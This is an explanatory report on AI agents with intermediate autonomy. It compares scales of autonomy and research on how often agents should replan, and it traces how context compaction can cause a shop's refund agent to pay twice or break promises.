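# Intermediate levels of autonomy in AI agents and their operational risks

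## What lies between a script and a fully capable agent

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, search records and move money. The simplest agents hardly differ from conventional automation, because a programmer has fixed nearly every step in advance. A fully capable agent could take on a long and unfamiliar job, keep track of it throughout and recognise when it should stop. Many of the agents that businesses run today fall between the two and are called intermediate agents. They choose some of their own actions but plan only sometimes, retain little of what they have done, and act through a handful of tools.

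The operational risk of a partly autonomous agent is the chance and size of the loss it can cause in ordinary operation, through errors, outages or misuse of its access. Examples are a payment sent twice and a customer record sent to the wrong person.

The word "agent" is little help in identifying systems with intermediate autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition in a field that has used the word since the 1970s, and it contrasts the wording of two leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires that the model itself determine how to proceed and which tools to use. A payroll program that runs every month would be an agent under OpenAI's wording but not under Anthropic's.

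*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions of an agent from computer science. The oldest and broadest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, including a thermostat. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues separates agents from scripts more clearly because it requires systems to pursue goals over an extended period "without their behavior having been specified in advance". In an intermediate agent, part of the behaviour is specified in advance and the rest is left open.

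### The parts of an agent

A language model is a program that continues the text it is given, having learned from a very large body of writing which continuations are likely. On its own it can only produce text, so to act it needs tools, which are functions in ordinary software that fetch information or change something. To call a tool, the model writes out the tool's name and the details it requires, such as an order number. The surrounding software reads that text, runs the function and returns the result to the model as more text.

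Everything the model works from must fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at one time. The window holds the developer's instructions, the customer's message, and the earlier tool calls and their results. A language model retains nothing between calls on its own, so the surrounding software must resupply the history, in full or in part, at every step. State is what the system retains about the task, its instructions and its past actions when it chooses the next step. If a fact drops out of the window and isn't stored in a file or database, the agent continues without it.

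The agent loop joins these parts together. Software places the latest information in the context window as an observation. The model's output then selects an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back into the window as the next observation. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call, or when it reaches the developer's limit on the number of rounds. Franklin and Graesser described the essential feature of such a loop in 1997, long before language models could run one, when they wrote that an autonomous agent acts "so as to affect what it senses in the future". Every action changes the information used for the next choice, so an early mistake can affect later choices.

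An agent "chooses" or "decides" when the model's output determines the next action and no rule had already fixed it. These words imply nothing about whether the agent has an inner life.

### One disputed refund

An online shop's refund agent illustrates the differences. It has tools to look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. It can issue refunds of up to $100 by itself, but the software holds larger payments until a staff member approves them. The shop's policy is to refund goods that arrive damaged if the customer reports the damage within 30 days of delivery.

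A customer writes that one of her two lamps arrived cracked, that she reported it a week ago and got no answer, and that she wants her money back. The lamps cost $45 each. According to the order record, the courier delivered them 33 days ago.

A script is software in which a programmer wrote every branch in advance. The shop's script would have the customer fill in a form, count the days since delivery, and send a standard refusal because 33 is more than 30. It cannot consider the earlier complaint because the form has no field for one. The script has no discretion, meaning that it makes no choices beyond those the rules settle in advance. Someone at the shop exercised judgement over such cases months earlier, when they set the limit at 30 days.

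A workflow is a fixed sequence of steps, some of which call a language model. A model could read the customer's message, classify it as a damage claim and draft a polite reply, while conventional code still compares the dates. The model has discretion over how it interprets the message and words the reply, but a fixed rule still determines whether money is paid.

The intermediate agent receives the customer's message and the text of the policy, and the model's output determines what happens next. Suppose it looks up the order and finds that the delivery date is outside the limit. The customer says she first wrote within the limit, but none of the agent's three tools can search old emails. The agent might refuse the refund. It might accept her claim and refund $45, or misread the complaint and refund both lamps for $90. The software would allow either payment because both are below $100. The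 agent might also ask her for a photograph. The policy doesn't specify how much weight to give an unconfirmed earlier report, so the agent's output determines that too. The agent therefore has discretion over what to check, how much to believe, how much to pay and what to tell the customer.

A fully capable agent would work from a plan. It would search the shop's mailbox for the earlier complaint, check the courier's notes, ask for a photograph and keep a lasting record of each finding. If it found the complaint unanswered, it would pay the claim. If it found nothing, it would recognise that the shop has never decided how to treat such a claim and would pass the decision to a person, which is called a handoff. So the fully capable agent has more discretion than the intermediate one at almost every step, and it uses some of that discretion to leave a decision to a person.

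A fully capable agent plans throughout, keeps a durable record, uses many tools and recognises when it should not proceed. No existing product fully matches this description, so it serves as an end point for comparison. The strongest agents of 2026 can work for hours on a software task without help, but that does not prove they recognise the limits of their competence. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), for instance, sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves but did not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. A fully capable agent can still be under human control. A shop could require a person to approve every payment the agent proposes without making the agent any less capable.

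### Three features that vary independently

Three features define the intermediate agent. First, it plans only sometimes. When it handles the cracked lamp, it may work out a sequence of checks or go straight to the refund tool. Second, its state is short-lived. The refund agent has the current exchange in its context window and perhaps a few notes, and most of that disappears when the case closes. Third, it has few tools, so it cannot reach some of the facts it needs, such as last week's email.

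Mixtures of planning and reflex are older than language models. Lassiter and Bent recount how earlier researchers distinguished deliberative agents, which reason over an internal model of the world, from reactive agents, which match each situation to a ready response. An accurate symbolic model of the world is hard to build, especially in time, while a purely reactive agent can act only in situations that its designer fully considered beforehand. Hybrid designs tried to combine quick responses with high-level planning, and their engineers can specify which part handles which situation. An intermediate agent that runs on a language model may have no such division, so it may plan its response to one customer's complaint but respond by reflex when another customer has the same complaint.

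A developer can change any one of the three features and leave the other two alone. If the shop adds a database in which the agent notes every claim a customer has ever made, the agent's state becomes durable. The agent still plans only at times and has the same three tools, plus whatever it needs to read its notes. If the shop instead connects forty tools, from stock control to courier bookings, the agent can act in many more ways, but its record of past actions is no better. The developer can also make the software require a written list of steps before the first tool call. The agent may then follow the list for six steps and lose it at the seventh, when the list drops out of the context window.

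"Intermediate" thus covers a range of designs, and two agents in that range may fail for quite different reasons. It would be a mistake to average an agent's features into one score, because a rating of "medium" would not help someone run an agent that plans very well but has no memory of its last payment.

### Autonomy, capability and reach

Three further properties need separate definitions because people often infer one from another. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its actions. Capability is what the system can do successfully when it is free to try. Reach is everything the system can change in the world through its tools, used alone or in combination, and its credentials, which are the passwords and permissions the tools run under.

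Removing the $100 threshold from the refund agent raises only its autonomy. The model is the same, and the refund tool could already pay out $500 once a person had approved it. If the threshold stays and a better model misreads fewer complaints, capability rises, but staff still approve the same class of payments and the tools touch the same records. Reach can also grow while the original model and the threshold stay in place. For example, changing one setting at the payment provider could let the refund tool pay any bank card, not only the one that paid for the order, and anyone who checked only the list of tools would miss the change.

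Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, similarly distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent's tools enlarge or restrict its agency. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it works through large volumes of sums in the background without user supervision.

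Kasirzadeh and Gabriel address this through efficacy, which combines how much an agent can change with how consequential its environment is. Their scale runs from E.0, for a system that only observes, to E.5, for comprehensive control over a physical environment. The refund agent fits the scale poorly because it issues a $90 payment without the human intermediaries that define a "mediated" environment, yet never handles the tangible objects that define a "physical" one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scale as a heuristic and mention speed and reversibility as possible additions. For an agent that makes payments, those two would probably be more informative than the distinction between mediated and physical environments.

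*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two meanings of autonomy: self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Under-reliance results when people hold back a machine that could do the work. The paper's example is the early Mars rovers, which a sizeable team of NASA engineers micromanaged because a failure would have cost so much. Over-trust results when people let a machine run more freely than its abilities justify.

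Over-trust takes a particular form in agents that choose their own actions in a loop. An agent may be able to issue a refund but unable to judge whether it should. The autonomy-competence gap is the gap between the actions an agent takes and its ability to judge whether it should take them, and better execution does not close it.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers were ranking levels of automation decades before language models existed. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, working on remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out ten levels between full human control and full computer control. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) then distinguished four functions that a system can perform: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. A designer can decide whether, and how far, to automate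 each one. The Society of Automotive Engineers, a standards body for the car industry, later defined six levels for vehicles, from no driving automation to a car that needs no driver under any conditions. Several scales for AI agents are derived from these six levels.

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers have designed it to operate without its user, and each of their five levels describes a role for that user. They argue that the level is a design decision, separate from what the agent can do and where it operates. In their example, the level changes while the model, tools, computer, and request stay the same. The request is for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since the release of ChatGPT.

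At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and opens the browser while the agent suggests search terms and summarises on demand. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who edits the agent's draft plan, keeps some of the tasks, and can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads the work and asks which strands of the literature deserve attention, and the user can request changes but may be unable to step in directly. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it lacks something like a password or needs consent for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read a log and use an emergency off-switch.

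The demonstration shows convincingly that a developer can hold a capable agent at a low level of autonomy. It is less convincing as evidence that a developer can choose any level regardless of the agent's capability. An agent at level 3 has to recognise when a consultation would help, and an agent at level 4 has to recognise which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list both as open questions. A shop that wants a person to approve every payment above $100 can write this rule into the software, however weak the model. But if it wants the agent to ask "when in doubt", it relies on the model to recognise when it should be unsure, so autonomy is no longer independent of capability.

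A similar difficulty affects the test that Feng and colleagues propose. They would have an independent body issue certificates stating the highest autonomy level at which an agent with a given model, prompts and tools may operate in a given environment. A new tool could invalidate the certificate. To find an agent's level, an evaluator would first run it alone, then add user involvement step by step until the agent passed some threshold of success. This measures how much help an agent needs, but their definition concerns how much involvement its designers built in. The intermediate agents most worth detecting are those that run unattended and fail in, say, half their cases. They would need a lot of help to pass, so the test would assign them a low level even though nothing in their design keeps a person involved.

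*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) ranks agents from L0 to L5 by the decisions they can make independently of a human teammate. At L0, a factory arm repeats its motions even when the part is missing. At L1, a grammar checker suggests corrections. At L2, a robotic vacuum cleaner cleans a room by itself but needs a person to deal with new obstacles. At L3, a surgical robot sutures a wound and calls the surgeon back if it meets unexpected bleeding. At L4, a warehouse robot works continuously, but supervisors can override it. At L5, a digital agronomist runs a farm with no oversight. The step from L2 to L3 matters most for intermediate agents. Agents at both levels act alone on well-defined sub-tasks, but only an L3 agent decides when to hand control to a human.

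Mirsky also assumes that every agent above L0 stays committed to a persistent mission, and argues that effective agents need memory that carries over between interactions. An agent whose instructions can drop out of its context window may not satisfy that assumption, whatever its level.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rank agents from A.0 to A.5 by how much they depend on a principal, the person or group for whom the agent acts. At A.0 the system can act only as the principal dictates. At A.1 it automates a single task. At A.2 it automates a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and ready to take control. At A.3 it performs most tasks independently and relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4 it performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances, with oversight in others. A.5 is full autonomy, which they consider undesirable unless the system's possible effects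 are wholly contained, its capabilities significantly limited and its alignment robust.

The refund agent gets a different place on each of the three scales.

| Scale | What the scale ranks | Place of the refund agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Level 4, user as approver | Staff take part only to approve refunds above $100 |
| Mirsky | Decisions the agent can make independently | L2, occasional autonomy | A fixed threshold triggers the handoff, and the agent has no say in it |
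| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Dependence on a principal | A.3, intermediate autonomy | It settles most claims alone and needs staff for the large ones |

All of these placements are correct. The shop's agent ranks high on a scale of user roles because it rarely involves a person, but low on Mirsky's scale because it cannot tell when it should involve one. A shop that knew only the first result might mistake its agent for an advanced one.

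Some placements also depend on a choice that the scales leave to the reader. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which for a refund is the customer, who approves nothing. If the agent asks whether she would prefer a replacement, her role is closer to that of a consultant, and the agent drops to level 3. The placements in the table assume that the staff are the user. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, someone could argue for A.4, on the ground that claims below $100 are the "certain circumstances" in which the agent needs no human involvement.

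Worse, the same improvement can move an agent up one scale and down another. Suppose the shop gets a better model, which picks out the doubtful claims and asks staff about them. On Mirsky's scale the agent rises from L2 to L3, because it now decides for itself when to hand over. On the scale of Feng and colleagues it falls from level 4 towards level 3, because its user is now a consultant rather than an approver. Anyone who takes "higher level" to mean "more dangerous" would draw opposite conclusions from the two scales, even though the agent has probably become safer.

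### Can one level describe an agent?

Levels of autonomy have drawn doubts almost since they were first proposed. According to a paper on the STS Roundtable website, Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected. Bradshaw and colleagues went further and called the levels a myth. They drew on a 2012 report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The task force found definitions of levels irrelevant to the real problems and recommended that the department abandon the debate over them. It argued that a mission consists of many functions that change as the mission proceeds, and that humans and computers can divide the work differently for each function.

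Bradshaw and colleagues add several reasons, three of which bear directly on agents. First, levels treat very different kinds of work, such as reasoning, deciding and acting, as equivalent. Second, the levels are not consistently ordinal, because it is often unclear whether a given action is "higher" or "lower" than another, as the improved refund agent shows. Third, autonomy is relative to context. A household thermostat works well without supervision in a home, but it was not designed for the Antarctic.

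The first complaint is a serious problem for the label "level 4, user as approver", because a manager may take it to mean that a person approves everything important. In the refund agent, a person approves only large payments. Nobody reads the emails before they go out, so even when the refund tool's threshold works perfectly, an email that wrongly promises a customer $400 leaves the shop with either an angry customer or a $400 loss. The complaint about context applies too. In the week after a product recall, the claims differ from those of an ordinary week and the policy may have changed overnight, but the agent's level stays the same on all three scales.

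The levels can still help to assign responsibility. Bradshaw and colleagues themselves insist that only people can answer for consequences and decide how much authority to delegate to a machine. A level is a short record of that delegation. If a fraudster obtains a $300 refund, the level "approver" shows that a member of staff had to look at the claim. If the shop had run the agent with observers only, the question of responsibility would go to whoever chose that level.

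Regulators and risk managers need a shorthand like this. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that without gradations, a single standard would apply to very different systems, burdening some needlessly and leaving dangerous gaps in the oversight of others. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter governance controls as autonomy rises. It also cites the automation levels for cars as evidence that such a scale can serve as a basis for both regulation and industry practice where safety is at stake.

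The objection and the reply are compatible because they concern different uses of a level. A single level is nearly worthless as a measure of how advanced or risky an agent is, but the more specific it is, the more useful it is for stating who must do what. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "agentic profiles" go part of the way towards specificity by rating a system separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, but they don't rate each of its functions separately. Parasuraman and colleagues had already proposed in 2000 deciding separately how far to automate each function.

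The refund agent combines two levels of autonomy. Order lookups, refunds up to $100 and all emails run at level 5, with staff as observers, while refunds above $100 run at level 4. A manager who sees this written down may well want to change the level for emails, since some of them promise money.

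## Planning only some of the time

A plan is a set of actions that an agent chooses before carrying them out, with an order for those that depend on one another. For the cracked lamp, the refund agent might plan to look up the order, ask for a photograph, refund $45 when the photograph arrives, and email the customer to confirm. A reactive step is an action the agent takes in response to the latest message or tool result, without working out what should follow. Plan reconsideration means checking whether a plan still suits the situation and then keeping, changing or dropping it. The agent is committed to its plan between these reviews.

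In a carefully built system, software enforces the commitment. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a guarded pipeline in which the agent follows its planned steps unless new evidence appears, a precondition no longer holds, or another trigger fires. The refund agent has no such enforcement. Its plan, when it has one, is a few lines of text in the context window, which the model's next output may or may not follow.

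*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) distinguishes explicit planning, in which the agent sets out several steps and may later revise them, from implicit planning, in which the model either works out each step as it comes or plans and acts in a single pass. The shop's staff can read an explicit plan before the agent issues a refund, but with implicit planning there may be no text to read, and the refund may be the first thing they see.

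### What makes an agent plan

The simplest way to trigger planning is through the prompt. ReAct, a widely used method, instructs the model to reason before every action. A developer who finds this wasteful might instead tell the model to plan "only when necessary". But when Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tried such instructions in *Learning When to Plan*, the models often planned every time or not at all.

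A developer can also schedule planning, so that the software prompts the model for a new plan every few steps or every few hours. A schedule only gives the agent an opportunity to plan, and some agents with scheduled wake-ups have seldom used them to pursue a plan. A third option is to train the model on many attempts at a task, so that it learns to plan at the points where planning has tended to help.

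Errors are the other common trigger. *PreFlect* (2026), for example, gives an agent a replanning operation for when progress stalls or a condition the plan relied on fails. Errors are convenient triggers because software can easily detect a failed tool call, but the agent may respond to one without planning. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* tests for this by examining the agent's behaviour after an error. It classes an agent that repeats the same call as reacting, and one that identifies the type of error and changes strategy as adapting.

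### The Tileworld experiments

Researchers were studying how often an agent should reconsider its plans long before language models could write plans. In *Introducing The Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) presented a simulated world for such experiments. An agent moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and scores points by delivering tiles to holes. Objects appear and disappear at rates the researcher sets, even while the agent deliberates. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best strategy for deciding when to reason would depend largely on the environment.

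Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents with different degrees of commitment. Bold agents carried out their whole plan before reconsidering it, and cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) gives the usual summary of the results, which is that bold agents did better in fairly static worlds and cautious agents did better in highly dynamic ones. The intuitive explanation is that reconsidering a plan seldom leads to a change when the world changes slowly, but when it changes quickly, an agent that doesn't reconsider will keep walking towards a hole that has disappeared.

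*Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, a later replication by Pollack, complicates this summary. It tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 speeds of change, with 51 trials for each combination. Each trial lasted as long as the agent would take to move 80,000 units of distance. The most committed agent outscored the least committed one at every speed, and the difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and the fastest. Its advantage was small in slow worlds because there was usually time to think everything over. The advantage grew as the world sped up and thinking time became scarce, then shrank again because the agent missed more and more opportunities by ignoring new options.

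When the world changes faster, an agent loses more by stopping to think, but also more by failing to think. Which loss is larger depends on how long a review takes, so a faster world doesn't always call for more frequent reviews. That may be why the usual summary and Pollack's results disagree about fast worlds. Her committed agents could still override a plan when a new option looked important enough.

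### How often to review a plan

This illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose an agent reviews its plan every *n* steps. Each review costs *r* and restores a good plan. At each step, there is a small probability *c* that a change in the world makes the plan outdated, and every step on an outdated plan costs *L*.

Spread over *n* steps, the review adds *r/n* to the cost of each step. If the world changes during the first step after a review, the agent takes *n* − 1 further steps on an outdated plan. If the change comes during the second step, it takes *n* − 2, and so on down to zero. These numbers add up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Multiplying by *cL* gives the expected loss between two reviews, and dividing by *n* gives the loss per step:

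cost per step ≈ *r/n* + *cL*(*n* − 1)/2

The approximation ignores the small chance of two changes between reviews. The cost is lowest when *n* is about √(2*r*/(*cL*)).

With *r* = 1, *c* = 0.02 and *L* = 4, the best interval is 5 steps, which costs 0.36 per step. Reviewing every 10 steps costs 0.46. Reviewing at every step costs 1.00, almost three times as much as the best interval, and all of that cost comes from reviews. If *L* rises to 50, reviewing every 1, 5 and 10 steps costs 1.00, 2.20 and 4.60 per step respectively, and no interval costs less than reviewing at every step.

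For the refund agent, *L* varies widely from one step to the next. A needless order lookup costs a fraction of a cent, while a mistaken payment can cost $90. An agent that plans at a fixed interval does so regardless of this difference.

The other two quantities vary as well. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that, for agents acting in physical or simulated environments, the text accompanying each replanning request grows during a task, which makes replanning slower and less predictable. In the illustration, *r* would rise with every message in a long dispute. Paglieri and colleagues point out that detailed plans go out of date sooner than general ones, which affects *c*. If the customer cancels her bank card, "Settle the claim within the policy" remains a valid plan, but "Refund $45 to the card that paid for the order" does not.

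The least realistic assumption is that every review restores a good plan. A language model may replace a good plan with a worse one.

### *Learning When to Plan*

Paglieri and colleagues weigh the benefit of a new plan against its drawbacks to determine when an agent should plan. The benefit is the improvement in expected future reward compared with keeping the old plan. The drawbacks are the text the model must generate, the delay, and instability. In their model, instability increases with how often the agent plans and how far its average plan falls short of a good one, so an agent that often writes mediocre plans keeps changing direction.

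The experiments tested planning frequency in two environments. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and fends off creatures, and earns rewards for 22 achievements. Partially-Observable Graph Search is a network of connected points in which the agent has to find a route to a target while seeing only the connections near its current position.

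The first experiments used Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, without further training. One version never wrote a plan, while the others wrote one at fixed intervals, from every step to much less often. Each version played 100 games. Paglieri and colleagues then trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to choose for itself when to plan. It first learned to imitate 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned at intervals of 2 to 12 steps. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. The table gives the main results for Crafter. Tokens are the word fragments that a model generates, and their number indicates how much computing it uses.

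| Model | Training for the game | When it plans | Average reward | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | None | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70 billion parameters | None | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70 billion parameters | None | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8 billion parameters | Imitation, then reinforcement | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8 billion parameters | Imitation, then reinforcement | When the model chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

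Planning every four steps earned the untrained model about 10% more reward than never planning. Planning at every step lost most of that gain and used more than three times as many tokens. In Tileworld, deliberation had a drawback because the world kept changing in the meantime. Crafter pauses while the model writes, so lost time can't explain why constant planning did worse.

Instability is a better explanation, and the graph search results support it. The researchers counted how often an agent in that task returned to the point it had left two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step backtracked the most and succeeded less often than agents that planned at moderate intervals. Agents that never planned also backtracked often, so planning occasionally seems to have made behaviour steadier.

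The pattern has exceptions. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model did worse in Crafter the more it planned. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the graph search when it never planned or planned roughly once at the start, perhaps because the task was too easy for it to need more. It did poorly with constant planning in Crafter partly because it sometimes confused the marker for a plan with other markers it had learned for its own reasoning. The gains are modest, the tasks are games, and the models are well behind the strongest of 2026. The experiments are good evidence that more planning isn't always better, but they don't establish an ideal planning frequency for a shop.

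The trained model slightly outscored the best version of the larger model while using 85% fewer tokens. Both stages of training mattered, since reinforcement learning without the imitation stage produced a planner that scored only 0.210, worse than the same model trained never to plan. Even the successful planner often managed its plans poorly. According to another language model that judged the games, it completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced a further 41% for good reason. About two in five plans were neither finished in that time nor dropped for good reason.

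*When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion outside language models. It describes a controller trained to choose between a fast reactive network and a slower planner in navigation and motion-planning tasks, with a measure of the reactive network's uncertainty as one of its inputs. The controller reached its goals sooner than agents that always planned or always reacted, and it planned less as the reactive network improved. The planner in these tasks was near-optimal and its main drawback was the time it took, so constant planning can be wasteful even when the plans are good.

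### Three failures in the refund agent

Suppose the agent responds to the complaint about the cracked lamp with a reactive step. The message looks like a damage claim, so the agent immediately calls the refund tool and pays $90 for both lamps. Even a short plan, such as looking up the order, checking what is broken and then paying, would have led the agent to ask how many lamps were damaged before it issued the refund. Because the payment is under the approval threshold, the tool returns a success message, and an agent that plans only after errors would not stop to plan. Planning at the next step would be too late, because none of the agent's tools can reverse the payment.

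In a second case, the agent plans well but sticks to its plan for too long. It looks up the order, asks for a photograph and plans to refund $45 when it arrives. The customer takes two days to send the photograph. Meanwhile, an employee reads her first complaint and posts a replacement lamp. When the photograph arrives, the agent issues the refund, the next step in its plan, so the customer has both a new lamp and her money.

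A review every five steps would probably not have prevented this, because the agent took hardly any steps during those two days. The chance that something changes depends on elapsed time as well as the number of actions, and a plan is most likely to become outdated while the agent is waiting for a reply.

The damage also spreads to later steps, since asking for the photograph, paying and confirming all depend on what the order record contains. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, calculates that if one randomly chosen action in a single chain of *n* actions breaks, the agent has to recheck (*n* + 1)/2 actions on average, including the broken one. For the four-step refund plan, that is 2.5 actions, compared with one if the steps were independent.

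Replanning can also cause failures. This time the agent emails the customer that she will receive $45 and needn't return the lamp. It then calls the refund tool, which returns an error because the payment provider is offline. The error triggers a new plan, in which the agent asks her to send the lamp back for inspection before any refund. This request might have been a reasonable first response to a damage claim, but now it breaks a promise, and she may already have thrown the lamp away.

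This can happen even when the email is still in the agent's context window, because the agent may plan from the present problem without treating the promise as binding. The software's design can make this more likely. In experiments by Paglieri and colleagues, each new plan replaced the old one in the model's context, so a commitment recorded only in the old plan would have disappeared with it.

Tewari offers a way to weigh such a change. An agent whose plan has broken can repair it, replace it, or abandon the goal and perhaps pass the problem to a person. A repaired plan may be worse than the best new plan, but it usually alters fewer actions, and each altered action disrupts anyone who was relying on the old plan. Tewari calls the cost of this disruption, per unit of change, the stability price. Suppose a new plan would be worth $5 more to the shop than repairing the old one by waiting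 and retrying the refund, but would change three actions instead of one. Repair is then the better choice if each changed action costs more than $2.50 in confusion and lost goodwill. This example is not Tewari's, and it ignores computing costs.

Tewari shows that if replanning takes no effort, the only reason to keep a worse plan is that others depend on it. This result is especially relevant to language models, which make new plans with little effort. The theory has so far been tested only through numerical checks of its own propositions and a rough comparison with a travel-planning benchmark, so it doesn't show how deployed agents behave. It also applies the same penalty to every changed action, which doesn't suit promises. Cancelling the refund costs the customer $45 and rewording the confirmation email costs her nothing, so a shop would do better to mark promised payments as steps that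 no new plan may remove.

### Would planning at every step solve the problem?

Planning before every action might have prevented these mistakes. The agent would have considered the number of broken lamps before paying, and it might have rechecked the order before paying for the lamp the shop had already replaced. Customers won't mind a delay of a few seconds. In the illustration above, no interval did better than reviewing at every step when mistakes were serious (*L* at 50), but that result depends on every review producing a good plan.

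Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, tested whether constant monitoring helps agents that answer questions by calling tools. Step-by-step agents chose one tool call, read the result and chose the next. Full-plan agents wrote all their calls in advance and replanned only when one failed. Four language models attempted about 3,000 questions in each mode, using databases and Wikipedia articles.

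Agents that planned fully and agents that worked step by step were similarly accurate in most settings, although the step-by-step agents typically used two to three times as many tokens. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, answered 80.4% of one set of database questions correctly with full plans and 80.6% step by step. Some differences were large, however. Working step by step lowered Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy from 84.5% to 69.1% on another set, but raised Qwen3-235B's from 51.7% to 61.5% on the Wikipedia questions.

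The step-by-step agents sometimes failed because they got stuck in loops. In the set where its accuracy fell sharply, Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical tool call in 29.3% of questions when working step by step and in 1.9% when working from a full plan. When the researchers made the Wikipedia search stricter, the rates rose to 66.9% and 13.9%. Otani and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to change its strategy after a failure if it has to write out all the remaining steps than if it considers only the next call.

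An agent can repeat a search without harm, but repeating a refund could pay the customer twice. This can happen if the payment provider completes a $45 refund but fails to send its confirmation, so the agent receives an error and repeats the call.

These experiments don't settle the objection. The step-by-step agents looked only one action ahead, so Paglieri and colleagues' agents that planned constantly are a closer test of writing a full plan every time. The questions had definite answers and the data didn't change, and Otani and colleagues accept that step-by-step work may be better for exploratory or fast-changing tasks. Neither study included irreversible payments or promises to a customer. Still, both make it seem unlikely that planning more often would reliably improve decisions, and each time an agent replans, it could drop the promise in the third case.

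When an agent reviews its plan may matter more than how often it does so. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested agents that work alongside a partner and replan when the partner's behaviour contradicts their expectations. In one setting, such an agent replanned 2.0 times per episode and scored 1,533. An agent that replanned every ten steps did so 43 times and scored 1,490, and one that let a separate language model decide when to replan did so 119 times and scored 1,480.

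The refund agent has an even simpler signal, because the software can detect every call to the refund tool before it runs. The shop could then require a fresh order lookup and a check of earlier promises, whether or not the model's output calls for them. The lookup would show the replacement lamp if the employee who posted it had recorded it on the order.

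## Keeping only a short record of the task

A past payment or promise can affect the refund agent's next action only if some record of it is in the agent's context window. The whole history of a short dispute fits there, but when a dispute is long or resumes after a few days, the agent works from whatever the surrounding software has kept.

### What the agent can consult

The model can use the information in an agent's current context without any extra step. But the history in that context grows with every message, and the software eventually makes room by compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter summary. According to *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compaction usually starts when the history reaches a set fraction of the context window. Some builders compact much sooner, and *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites reports of compaction at only 5,000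 to 20,000 tokens. One reason to compact early is "context rot", the tendency of models to perform worse as their input grows.

After compaction, the summary replaces the history. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model no longer receives the discarded material in later steps of the session. The software may still have a full transcript on disk, but it doesn't affect the agent until something copies part of it back into the context window.

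Memory files are a third source, and they outlast the session. OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging, tools and scheduled tasks, keeps its memory in ordinary text files. According to its documentation page *Memory*, the model "remembers" only what gets written to disk. The agent adds entries to a daily log and reads today's and yesterday's logs at the start of a session. A second file, MEMORY.md, holds selected notes for the long term. *Agents of Chaos* describes how the agent can also search its memory files by meaning. On every turn, OpenClaw inserts into the context a separate set of files containing the agent's operating instructions and facts about its user.

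As the context window fills up, OpenClaw also prompts the agent to write important information to its memory files. It then compacts the history, and the agent continues from the summary, with the saved notes available to search. The notes preserve a fact only if the agent selects it as important, and the fact is useful later only if the agent reads the file again.

Finally, the agent can use a tool call to check the outside system, which for a refund means the shop's order database and the payment provider. If the order record lists refunds, a lookup can reveal one that is missing from the agent's context, summary and memory files.

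### Two histories, one record

State aliasing occurs when two different histories, *H*₁ and *H*₂, leave the agent with the same record, so that *C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂), where *C* is the compaction step. The model then receives identical text in both cases, so each possible next action has the same probability in both. The agent may still act differently on different runs, but only by chance.

Suppose the refund agent's summary reads, "One lamp cracked, $45. Photograph received. Claim qualifies for a refund. Next step: settle the claim." The agent may have paid the refund just before compaction, with the payment omitted from the summary, or it may not have paid anything before compaction.

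| What happened before compaction | If the agent now pays $45 | If the agent now pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| It had already paid the refund | The customer receives $90 | Correct |
| It had not paid the refund | Correct | The customer receives nothing |

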